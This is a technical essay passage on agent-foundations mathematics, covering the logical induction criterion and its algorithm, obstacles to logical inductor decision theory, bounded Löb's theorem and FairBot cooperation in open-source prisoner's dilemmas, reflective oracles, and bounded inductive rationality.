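The best argument for the criterion is that any efficient method of spotting a pattern in mathematics is also a way to make money from prices that don't reflect the pattern. Suppose a quick program writes out a list of provable sentences whose proofs get longer very fast. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1.

If the reasoner's price for the nth sentence on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit and start again. It would never risk more than a dollar, and its profits would grow without limit. The trader can wait even though the proof of the nth sentence might not appear for 2ⁿ days. "Logical Induction" compares the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved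 claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so some trader can already know it on day n. The day-n price of "the nth digit is a 7" must therefore approach $1 if the digit is a 7 and $0 if it isn't, not 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is Ackermann's fast-growing function, because no trader is likely to know that digit by day n. The price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided that sevens make up a tenth of these digits and no strategy can pick out a group where they are more or less common.

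Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs approach a total of $1, even if nobody can prove the general rule or run the program in time.

Traders could exploit sentences about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at any other price would win whatever the price was. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The prices of these sentences approach 80 cents, eventually so closely that traders can't tell whether they are above or below it.

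This also gives a partial answer to how a reasoner can trust its future self. The probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence, conditional on its later assigning that sentence more than 95 percent, is eventually at least about 95 percent. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the trust comes from experience rather than proof. A logical inductor also comes to assign high probability to there being no contradiction in arithmetic among proofs up to any length that a computable function can specify. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent with no limit on proof length stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

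### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three subroutines. One of these, MarketMaker, sets prices against a single trader by searching for prices at which the trader's strategy for that day gains almost nothing in any world.

Suppose a trader's order is 0.7 − p shares when the price is p dollars, so that it buys below 70 cents and sells above. One way to adjust the price is to add the order to it, keeping the result between 0 and 1. This gives p + (0.7 − p) = 0.7, and at that price the trader does nothing. If a trader always buys one share, the same rule pushes the price to $1, where buying can't make a profit. With many sentences the orders can depend on all the prices at once, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays put under the adjustment. (The theorem applies only to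 continuous rules, which is the other reason for requiring continuous strategies.)

Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find these prices, so MarketMaker approximates them by brute force. On day n, it goes through the possible lists of sentences and fractional prices and stops at the first one that lets the trader gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day. For twenty sentences, prices in whole cents already allow 101^20 combinations, or about 1.2 × 10^40, and MarketMaker has to check each one against about a million ways of calling the sentences true or false. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain on day 30 is about a billionth of a dollar. Over all days, the trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1.

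Budgeter limits a trader's losses to b dollars by scaling down any order that could put the trader further into debt in some world. It does not change the orders of traders that never risk losing more than that. The algorithm needs this limit because it then combines many traders, and one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited profits.

TradingFirm does the combining. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n the firm includes the first n traders, with a separate copy of each for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Since each copy can lose at most b dollars before this scaling,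 the most the firm can lose is

Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = $2,

where the sum runs over all k and b.

The algorithm consists of running MarketMaker against TradingFirm. If some trader exploited the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits and lose at most $2 on the other traders. The firm's profits would then be unlimited too, but MarketMaker keeps them below $1, so no trader exploits the market.

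### Seventeen desiderata

The case for the criterion as an account of good reasoning rests mostly on the properties it implies. Logical inductors satisfy all twelve desiderata in Garrabrant and colleagues' shorter 2017 paper, but the 2016 paper lists five more.

Logical inductors fail three of the five additional criteria. They are inefficient, and they don't focus their computation on the questions that matter for a decision. They also don't become certain of a general law as they see more instances of it, which is why a logical inductor never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. It is unclear whether they meet the other two criteria, which are giving sensible answers about what would follow if a known theorem were false, and letting old evidence support a new theory, as the known oddity in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity.

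The failure about general laws was unavoidable, because no computable method can become certain of every true general law in this way and also have beliefs that are logically consistent in the limit. Each property sounds reasonable alone, and it takes a proof to discover that they conflict. This makes it more informative that Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the first twelve properties, at least in the versions they made precise, are jointly satisfiable in the sense used earlier.

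Deriving ten successes from two assumptions is weaker evidence that the criterion captures good reasoning than it sounds. The ten aren't independent tests, because many of the proofs use the same idea of a trader that profits whenever the property fails. The formal properties are also often weaker than the informal requirements behind them. For example, one informal requirement is that a reasoner should never be completely certain of something without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the probability a logical inductor assigns to an unprovable sentence is less than 1 in the limit, so it can still violate the requirement on any given day.

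Sometimes there is a good reason to change the informal version. Informally, a reasoner is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the sentences it considers 80 percent likely turn out to be true. But a billion sentences might all depend on whether one unknowable digit of pi is even. A good reasoner gives each of them 50 percent, and then either all or none turn out to be true, so its record looks terrible although it did nothing wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a more limited result. If the frequency of truth among the sentences given probabilities near 80 percent converges, it converges to about 80 percent.

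"Logical Induction" acknowledges that people can disagree about whether a property counts as achieved when it holds only asymptotically, or when the errors shrink very slowly. Most of the result's practical value depends on whether such a property counts.

### Nonsense for the first 10^100 days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove *closure under finite perturbations*, which means that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. They give the example of setting every price on day 23 to zero, which doesn't change whether the market is a logical inductor.

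A reasoner can be wrong for any finite number of days and still be a logical inductor. For example, if we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first 10^100 days with nonsense, so that "1 + 1 = 3" cost a dollar and "1 + 1 = 2" cost nothing, it would still be a logical inductor. Even if it got through a billion billion days every second, the nonsense would last for 10^82 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

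A logical inductor remains one if its prices are replaced with nonsense for finitely many days. The proof is simple when the market gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences each day, as the algorithm's market does. Suppose a trader exploits the spoiled market. You can build another trader that stores a table of the nonsense prices, does nothing during the bad days, and afterwards uses the table to place exactly the orders the original trader would have placed. The table may be gigantic, but its size is fixed, so the new trader still runs in polynomial time. The two traders' fortunes differ only by what the original gained or lost during the bad days, which is a limited amount. The new trader therefore exploits the unspoiled market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

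It follows that every finite record of prices is the beginning of some logical inductor's record, so watching a reasoner for any finite time cannot show whether it is a logical inductor. The logical induction criterion excludes the earlier reasoner that is certain of every sentence until it finds a disproof, because that reasoner makes the same kind of mistake forever. But a reasoner can behave in exactly that way for the first 10^100 days and still satisfy the criterion.

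The phrase "in a timely manner", used throughout the 2016 paper, has the same gap. It means that for any margin of error there is a day N after which the nth price on day n is always within that margin, but the definition puts no limit on N. Even without sabotage, the early prices can be very odd. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a logical inductor that, on day 17, prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200 percent given B.

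The perturbation theorem is about everything that meets the criterion, and someone might hope that the particular algorithm does better. Its construction does imply a limit on how much a trader can win. Suppose the kth trader never needs a budget of more than b dollars, and let G be its profit from day k, when the firm first includes it. The firm gets 2^(−k−b) of that profit, loses at most $2 elsewhere and gains less than $1 overall. So

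2^(−k−b) · G − 2 < 1, and therefore G < 3 · 2^(k+b).

For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, this permits a profit of about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. A trader that reinvests its winnings will reach the limit much sooner, but the firm has to add it first. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text. The firm adds one entry from its list each day, so whatever the list's order, at least half of those programs are added after day 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. Until then, nothing in the construction makes the prices reflect a pattern that only those programs would detect.

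Solomonoff's bound is much better in this respect, because it limits the total error from the first prediction onwards.

Part of this weakness would affect any computable reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, a day such that the sentence's price stays within 10 cents of its final value from that day on. You could then compute the price on that day and answer "yes" if it was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. Every provable sentence would get a yes and every disprovable one a no. But a program could apply this test to the sentence "this program outputs 0", then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The test would be wrong either way, so no program can compute such a day for every sentence. This argument doesn't rule out useful bounds for particular kinds of sentence, and a critic could reasonably ask for those.

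Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that its properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how fast they converge. They describe the result as "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty".

### Whether the result makes rationality more bounded

Abram Demski, whose earlier work on probabilities for logical sentences supplied part of the framework, rejects the charge that logical induction is one more study of perfect rationality. He thinks its main contribution is to make rationality more bounded, because the problem it addresses arises only for agents with limited computing power. The criterion also describes how a reasoner improves over time, whereas classical theories describe a perfect state that real reasoners fall short of. Demski contrasts it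 with AIXItl, which he sees as an attempt to force an uncomputable idea into a computable form. He grants that logical induction still needs massive computing power.

He is right that a logical inductor is limited in what it knows. Under the old betting argument for the laws of probability, anyone who didn't know a digit of pi counted as irrational. A logical inductor can be ignorant of most of mathematics, and it loses money without limit only if it keeps missing something that an efficient program could have noticed. It can also form sensible beliefs about mathematical claims long before they are proved. None of this was true of AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor.

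But a logical inductor isn't limited in how much it computes, and it can't be a polynomial-time program. Suppose one were, and consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A polynomial-time trader could then compute the price in advance. If the price was below 50 cents, the trader would buy a share, and the sentence would be true. Otherwise the trader would sell a share, and the sentence would be false. Either way, the trader would make at least 50 cents. By waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it would exploit the market at little risk.

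A logical inductor must therefore compute more than the traders it competes with, which is the same problem AIXItl had. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that you can choose a stricter definition of efficiency, such as running time that grows with the square of n, and get a "dumber" but faster inductor. This flexibility is useful, but the framework still compares a reasoner with weaker opponents, so it doesn't show how to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

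The perturbation theorem raises a different difficulty for Demski's defence. If the criterion is meant to describe improvement, it is odd that it doesn't require any within the lifetime of the universe. An agent that must act before a deadline learns nothing from meeting the criterion about how well it is reasoning.

One reply is that this is true of every asymptotic standard, including useful ones such as polynomial time. If you make a fast program extremely slow on its first 10^100 inputs, it is still a polynomial-time program. Computer scientists aren't troubled by this, because the polynomial-time programs people write tend to be fast on the inputs they care about. This is a good reply, and it shows that closure under finite perturbations doesn't make a definition worthless. But computer scientists have many practical programs that support their use of polynomial time, and the algorithm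 in the 2016 paper offers no such support, because it begins with a brute-force search and a queue of 2^100 programs.

So Demski's claim holds for the question the criterion addresses, which is how to have reasonable beliefs about things you haven't yet proved, but not for what the theorem guarantees to an agent with a deadline.

People were still looking for more practical versions in 2026. One suggestion is to require only that *simple* traders can't exploit the market, and to put the simplest traders first on the list. This might stop an inductor from devoting effort to arbitrary patterns, but it wouldn't fix the problem with early prices, because every logical inductor already meets the weaker requirement, including those whose prices are nonsense for the first 10^100 days.

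### Actions that the agent never takes

The 2016 paper presents logical induction as a theory of belief, and explicitly not as a method for making decisions. But an agent needs beliefs to make decisions, so it was natural to try building an agent on a logical inductor. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant explains why the obvious way of doing this fails.

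His main example is the same choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill that the proof-searching agent got wrong. This time the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate how much money it will get if it takes each bill, and it takes the one with the higher estimate. Garrabrant shows that there is a logical inductor for which the agent takes the $5 every time.

In this market, one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and, for example, nothing if it takes the $10. Each bet is called off if its condition doesn't come true. The agent sees the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate and its bet about the $10 is called off, so the trader loses nothing. It makes the same bets in the next round, and no other trader has enough money to move the prices.

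The criterion can't prevent this because conditional probabilities are ratios. The probability of getting $10 if the agent takes the $10 is the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" divided by the price of "the agent takes the $10". Suppose the second price is a tenth of a cent. The conditional probability is then 1 if the first price is also a tenth of a cent, and 0 if the first price is zero. The agent never takes the $10, so both sentences are false, and in either case each price is within a tenth of a cent of the truth. Prices can therefore be almost perfect and still imply any conditional probability given an action that the agent won't take.

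AIXI with a dogmatic prior had the same trouble. There the threat came from the prior, and here it comes from a rich trader.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random. The agent then learns that the $10 is worth $10 and eventually takes it whenever it isn't exploring. As with BayesExp, exploring can be disastrous. An agent that tries each action with probability one in a thousand will try the worst one about a thousand times in a million decisions.

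Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that an action taken as an experiment can have different effects from the same action taken deliberately. Suppose the agent gets the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and can't foresee its experiments. If the agent nearly always takes the $5, it earns about $105 each time. When it takes the $10 as an experiment, the predictor still expects it to take the $5, so it earns about $110. The agent learns that the $10 is better and switches. The predictor then comes to expect the $10, and the agent earns only about $10 each time.

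Whether this is a mistake depends on a disputed point in decision theory. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice should count will say the agent was right to take the larger bill each time, since its choice couldn't change the prediction. Garrabrant thinks the agent missed a reward, and people who favour cooperating with your own copy say the same about two copies that both defect.

His other obstacle concerns information that an agent would have been better off ignoring. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets an extra $100 if a powerful predictor, who doesn't know the result, expects it to take the $5 on tails. Before the toss, the best plan is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, for an average of $57.50. But once the agent sees tails, it has no reason to take the smaller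 bill, and if it sees heads, it can't control what it would have done on tails. So it always takes the $10 and averages $10.

Garrabrant compares this to poker, where it can help to play a weak hand the same way as a strong one. An agent that foresaw the problem would want to rewrite itself before the toss. For ordinary uncertainty, decision theorists address the problem by having the agent choose a complete plan using the beliefs it had before it learned anything. Nobody knew how to apply this to a logical inductor, because it has no original set of beliefs that it could sensibly go back to.

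Readers of Garrabrant's post proposed repairs, such as adding rich traders who bet that every action has at least some small probability, to bankrupt the troublesome trader. Another reader replied that this wouldn't work, because a conditional bet loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the action, whatever probability the market gives it.

A more successful proposal requires the inductor to give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved and to obey the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Taking the $10 provably brings $10, so the conditional probability then has to be right. This solves the example, but only because a proof connects the action to the reward. People hoped to use logical inductors to build agents for cases without such proofs, where the agents would have to learn from experience what their actions do.

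It is also unclear how much weight to give an example that depends on one very rich trader. A commenter defended it as a worst case, which researchers have to use because the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse in detail. A different order of traders could produce an agent that takes the $10. The designer told the first agent to get as much money as it could, so taking the $5 defeats the designer's aim, even if the agent's behaviour can be described as a preference for the $5. The criterion does not distinguish the two markets, which is one reason a later theory, bounded inductive rationality, makes the agent's choices part of its criterion.

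## Replacing unbounded constructions with bounded ones

Many theorems in agent foundations are about agents with unlimited computing power, and the people who prove them often hope to add realistic limits later. This can fail badly, as with AIXItl, which is computable but needs an astronomical amount of computation to choose a single action. The approach has worked best for programs that read each other's source code.

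### FairBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

Now suppose that people enter programs to play for them, and that each program can read its opponent's code before it moves. Your choice of program can then affect how the opponent plays, so you may do better by cooperating. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a simple example, now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can take advantage of either. But if you add a comment to one copy, which makes no difference to how it runs, both will defect. Running the opponent's program to see what it does also fails if both programs do it, because each simulation starts another and neither finishes.

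*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analysed a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs by encoding them as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

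FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, though this is harder to see. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's, so you might expect both searches to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and academics what a version of FairBot with a limited search does against a copy of itself, and around 95 percent guessed that it defects.

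### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let □P mean "there is a proof of P". By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove □P → P also prove P. This is the theorem that led the earlier proof-searching agent to take the $5. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two programs can be in different programming languages.

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 will, so □B → A. For the same reason, □A → B. The axioms can prove both of these from the programs' code.
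2. A proof of "A and B" easily gives you a proof of A and a proof of B. So if □(A and B), then □A and □B.
3. Together, these steps prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof of this result.

The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies mainly on Löb's theorem, whose own proof shows why there is no endless regress. Let C be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", so the axioms prove □C → C. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "□ψ → C".

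Suppose there is a proof of ψ. Then there is a proof of □ψ → C. There is also a proof of □ψ, because the axioms can verify any particular proof, and combining the two gives a proof of C. So □ψ implies □C, which implies C. But "□ψ implies C" is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. The axioms can verify this proof, which gives □ψ, and C follows. The argument uses self-reference once, through ψ, instead of a series of proofs about proofs.

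### An unlimited search for proofs

The last step of the FairBot argument assumes that if a proof exists, the programs will find it. FairBot as defined searches through proofs of every length. If its opponent always defects, there is no proof to find, and FairBot would have to finish an infinite search before it could defect.

Barasz and colleagues described their agents as algorithms but proved their theorems about logical formulas. They acknowledged the substitution, calling it a "bait-and-switch", and justified it with a bridge claim they didn't prove, that logicians had bounded versions of all their tools and that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for real algorithms.

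Let FairBot_k be a program that searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. If k is 10, it defects against everyone, including itself, because no relevant proof is that short. So the claim that two FairBots cooperate is false for some bounded FairBots.

We also can't just add a fixed limit on proof length to Löb's theorem. Write □ₖP for "there is a proof of P with at most k symbols". If the axioms are consistent, checking every string of up to 100 symbols will confirm that none of them proves 0 = 1. Because this check is finite, the axioms can prove that □₁₀₀(0 = 1) is false, and therefore that □₁₀₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem held with a fixed limit, the axioms would then prove that 0 = 1.

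### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, avoids this problem by treating all the limits at once. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows with k. Suppose the axioms prove

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

If f grows fast enough, there is a number K such that the axioms prove p(k) for every k greater than K.

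The example of 0 = 1 doesn't refute this version. For any particular length limit, the axioms can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof within that limit. But a single proof from the axioms that covered every limit would show that they are consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, and f(k) is k. One short proof, based on the program's code, establishes the required condition for every k. So two copies of FairBot_k cooperate whenever k is large enough.

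Critch follows the steps of the proof of Löb's theorem but counts the symbols. A single proof of fixed length establishes ψ for all large k. To get the case for a particular k, you add a line with that number written out. The line is short, since even 10^100 has only 333 binary digits. Verifying the proof and combining it with others adds more length, but the total still grows far more slowly than k.

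Suppose the FairBots need a proof of 1,000,000 + 1,000 log₂ k symbols. If k is 1,000,000, the proof is about 20,000 symbols too long and both programs defect. If k is 1,100,000, the proof fits easily and both cooperate.

The bounded theorem has conditions that nobody needed to mention when proofs could be any length:

- The proof system must write numbers compactly. Traditional Peano arithmetic writes 5 as SSSSS0, so writing out k would use up the whole budget.
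- It must allow abbreviations, so that a long expression doesn't have to appear in full each time.
- Verifying a proof inside another proof must not lengthen it too much. Critch and colleagues assume that it multiplies the length by at most a constant, which they consider realistic.
- The limit k must be above the threshold K.

Critch also extends the result to pairs of different programs with different budgets. Both budgets must be large enough, and each program must search for longer when its opponent's code is longer.

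This is a good candidate for lemma-incorporation. The hidden lemma, that a program will find any proof that exists, fails for FairBot_10. The repaired theorem replaces it with conditions that come from the proof itself, and you can see which step needs each condition, as with uniform convergence in Cauchy's theorem. Unlike Cauchy's theorem, which was false as it was usually understood, the 2014 theorem is true of the unlimited agents it describes, and only the claim that it carries over to programs people could run needed repair.

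### Proving that a search has failed

Critch's repair doesn't cover everything in the 2014 paper. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as wasteful and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

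To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove this about an unlimited search, because inconsistent axioms would prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for this step, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

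When a search for proofs of at most k symbols fails, the ordinary axioms can always prove that it failed by checking every string up to that length. But that proof may be much longer than k symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that sometimes no short proof exists. The paper's AntiBot plays against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, and otherwise it defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, which makes "AntiBot defects" a true statement with no proof of at most k symbols.

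For other programs, Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open question in logic: can a system prove, in about n symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to n symbols long? Until someone answers this, Duclaux and colleagues can't determine the outcome of some matches. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem and said it was unclear whether all of the 2014 agents had bounded versions. The bridge claim is therefore established for FairBot, but not for everything it was meant to cover.

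Another open problem from Critch and colleagues turned out to need a different hidden condition. It involves CUPOD, a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot, but by the bounded Löb theorem two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated. Symmetry seems to support this. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they should take opposite actions, and FairBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable.

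Critch and colleagues pointed out that the swap doesn't change the proof checker, which may treat the two actions differently. For instance, if one action had a longer name, a proof about it might exceed the budget while the matching proof about the other action did not. Duclaux and colleagues specified a proof system that treats the actions alike, so that swapping them turns any proof into another of the same length. Under that condition, the conjecture is true for every k.

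Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. This is useful because even experts make mistakes about these programs. For example, Critch and colleagues set an exercise, which they marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They answered that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects. Since CooperateBot never defects, the statement amounts to "I won't cooperate". The program therefore defects if it can prove that it will defect, and Löb's theorem implies that such a program defects.

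### What still separates FairBot from real agents

Critch proves that the threshold K exists but gives no value for it, so the bounded theorem is still an asymptotic guarantee in that respect. However, k is a budget that a designer can choose in advance, not a number of days that an agent has to wait.

The theorem also bounds the length of proofs but not the time needed to find them. Critch and colleagues' sample program tries every string of up to k characters from a 100-character alphabet. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings per second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished the 18-character strings. They reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the program tried the right proof first, it would finish in a fraction of a second, and they conjecture that a good search method could make FairBot practical on an ordinary computer. This seems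 plausible when two FairBots play each other, because people already know what the proof looks like, but it is less helpful for unfamiliar opponents.

Other programs avoid the regress with less computation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists several programs that cooperate with themselves, including one that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability, such as 1 percent, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average, and both cooperate. But the program is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot 1 percent of the time.

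FairBot also needs its opponent's exact code, and the code must be simple enough to prove things about. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. To make the conditions somewhat more realistic, they gave each of eight programs only partial information about its opponent. With one setting for how cautious the programs were, only mutual defection was stable when this information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about who the opponent was. At 48 percent, full cooperation was stable too. But a FairBot that relies on partial information can be wrong about its opponent, so it can be exploited.

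*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept. This is fair in that the theorem shows programs can cooperate without being identical and without risking exploitation. But it doesn't show that a rational agent should cooperate with its own copy. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice matter can consistently enter FairBot in a tournament, because the opponent will read its code and respond to it. The old dispute over cooperating with a copy is about an agent whose choice doesn't affect what the copy does.

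### Reflective oracles

Sometimes people can remove only part of an idealisation. The *grain of truth problem*, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993, concerns players who learn to predict each other over a long series of games. This works if each player starts by giving some positive probability, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. But each player's best strategy depends on predicting opponents who are also predicting that player, and it is often too complicated to be among the strategies the players consider possible. Reflective oracles, which some versions of AIXI use to model themselves, solve the problem if every strategy can use the same one. If a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 0 or 1, then outputs the less likely one, the oracle remains consistent by answering at random, which makes the two outputs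 equally likely. With such an oracle, a large set of strategies contains both every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set.

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein presented this as a "formal solution" and proved that one such oracle is limit-computable. No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to arbitrary precision. If one could, another program could work out the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, with no randomness to keep the oracle consistent. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one for players who know which game they are repeating, and prove that play gets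 arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For players who don't know the game, they give limit-computable strategies based on Thompson sampling that eventually come close to the best responses in any computable game. The repair is partial because the strategies are only limit-computable and all the players must share the same oracle.

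### Bounded inductive rationality

The 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality starts with limited agents instead of adding limits to an ideal one. An agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates the reward for that option. A *hypothesis* is an efficient program that, in each round, outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

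The criterion has two parts. One is that the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, so that the limit of

(1/T) Σ (estimate − reward)

over the first T rounds is at most zero. The other concerns any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may ignore such a hypothesis only if it has tested it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

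This deals with the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose taking the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 gives a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. It never fails a test, so the agent can't keep estimating its reward at less than 1. The agent isn't allowed to overestimate either, so its average reward must approach 1, which means it takes the $10 in nearly every round. The logical induction criterion couldn't guarantee this because it applies only to beliefs.

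The same argument shows that whenever an efficient program can find an option with a guaranteed reward, the agent does at least that well on average in the long run. The agent also learns to value lotteries at their average reward, even when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact that is too hard to compute. For example, if a ticket pays a dollar when an unpredictable digit of pi is a 7, and sevens make up a tenth of such digits, the agent learns to choose the ticket over 5 cents but to choose 15 cents over the ticket.

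An auction is one way to build such an agent. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Small allowances let it try again occasionally. The agent can start with a few hypotheses and add others slowly, so it needs only a little more time per decision than the hypotheses do, and far less than it would need to search through every possible list of prices.

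The guarantees are still asymptotic. As with a logical inductor, any finite run of bad choices at the start makes no difference, provided that it doesn't affect later rewards. The agent may even keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. For example, if it chose badly in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 bad choices in the first million rounds, which would lower its average reward by at most 0.001. Some of this leniency is necessary, because the agent has to keep testing hypotheses that may be wrong. But, as with asymptotic optimality, an agent can still meet the criterion after a test leads it into a trap.

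The theory also leaves open what such agents do when they play each other. Its *folk theorem* allows many outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point by defecting, so both mutual defection and mutual cooperation are possible. Cooperation can last if the agents test defection in the same rounds, because a hypothesis that predicts 3 points for defecting then gets only 1 and fails its tests. If one agent tested defection while the other cooperated, the defector would get the 3 points and the hypothesis would pass.

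### Which properties survive

You can test whether an idealisation can be removed by writing a resource limit into the theorem and working out how much of the resource each step of the proof requires. FairBot is unexploitable at any limit, because this depends only on the axioms proving nothing false. It still cooperates with other FairBots when the limit is above a threshold, because the length of the proof grows more slowly than the limit.

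Bounded constructions have to give up some other properties. No budget k allows AntiBot to find a proof of what it will do, and no program can compute a reflective oracle to arbitrary precision. A faster computer wouldn't help, because a program with either ability could use it to contradict itself. Bounded inductive rationality gives no guarantee about any particular decision, only about averages.

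The bounded PrudentBot differs from these because, as of 2022, nobody had shown that it was impossible. All that was lacking was a way to track proof lengths. The same is true of the missing value of K. Critch and colleagues asked for a version of the theorem that calculates how many symbols each proof needs, so that a designer could choose a budget and know it was enough.

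## Whether to solve the problem with unlimited computing power first

Critch's theorem about bounded FairBots began as a theorem about programs with no limits, but starting from unlimited computing power also led to AIXItl, which nobody could ever run. In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, describes the method as working out what a program would do, even if running it would take more computing power than the physical world could supply. His main argument for studying real agents this way is that if you can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you can't solve it on a real computer either, so you must be confused about what the problem requires.

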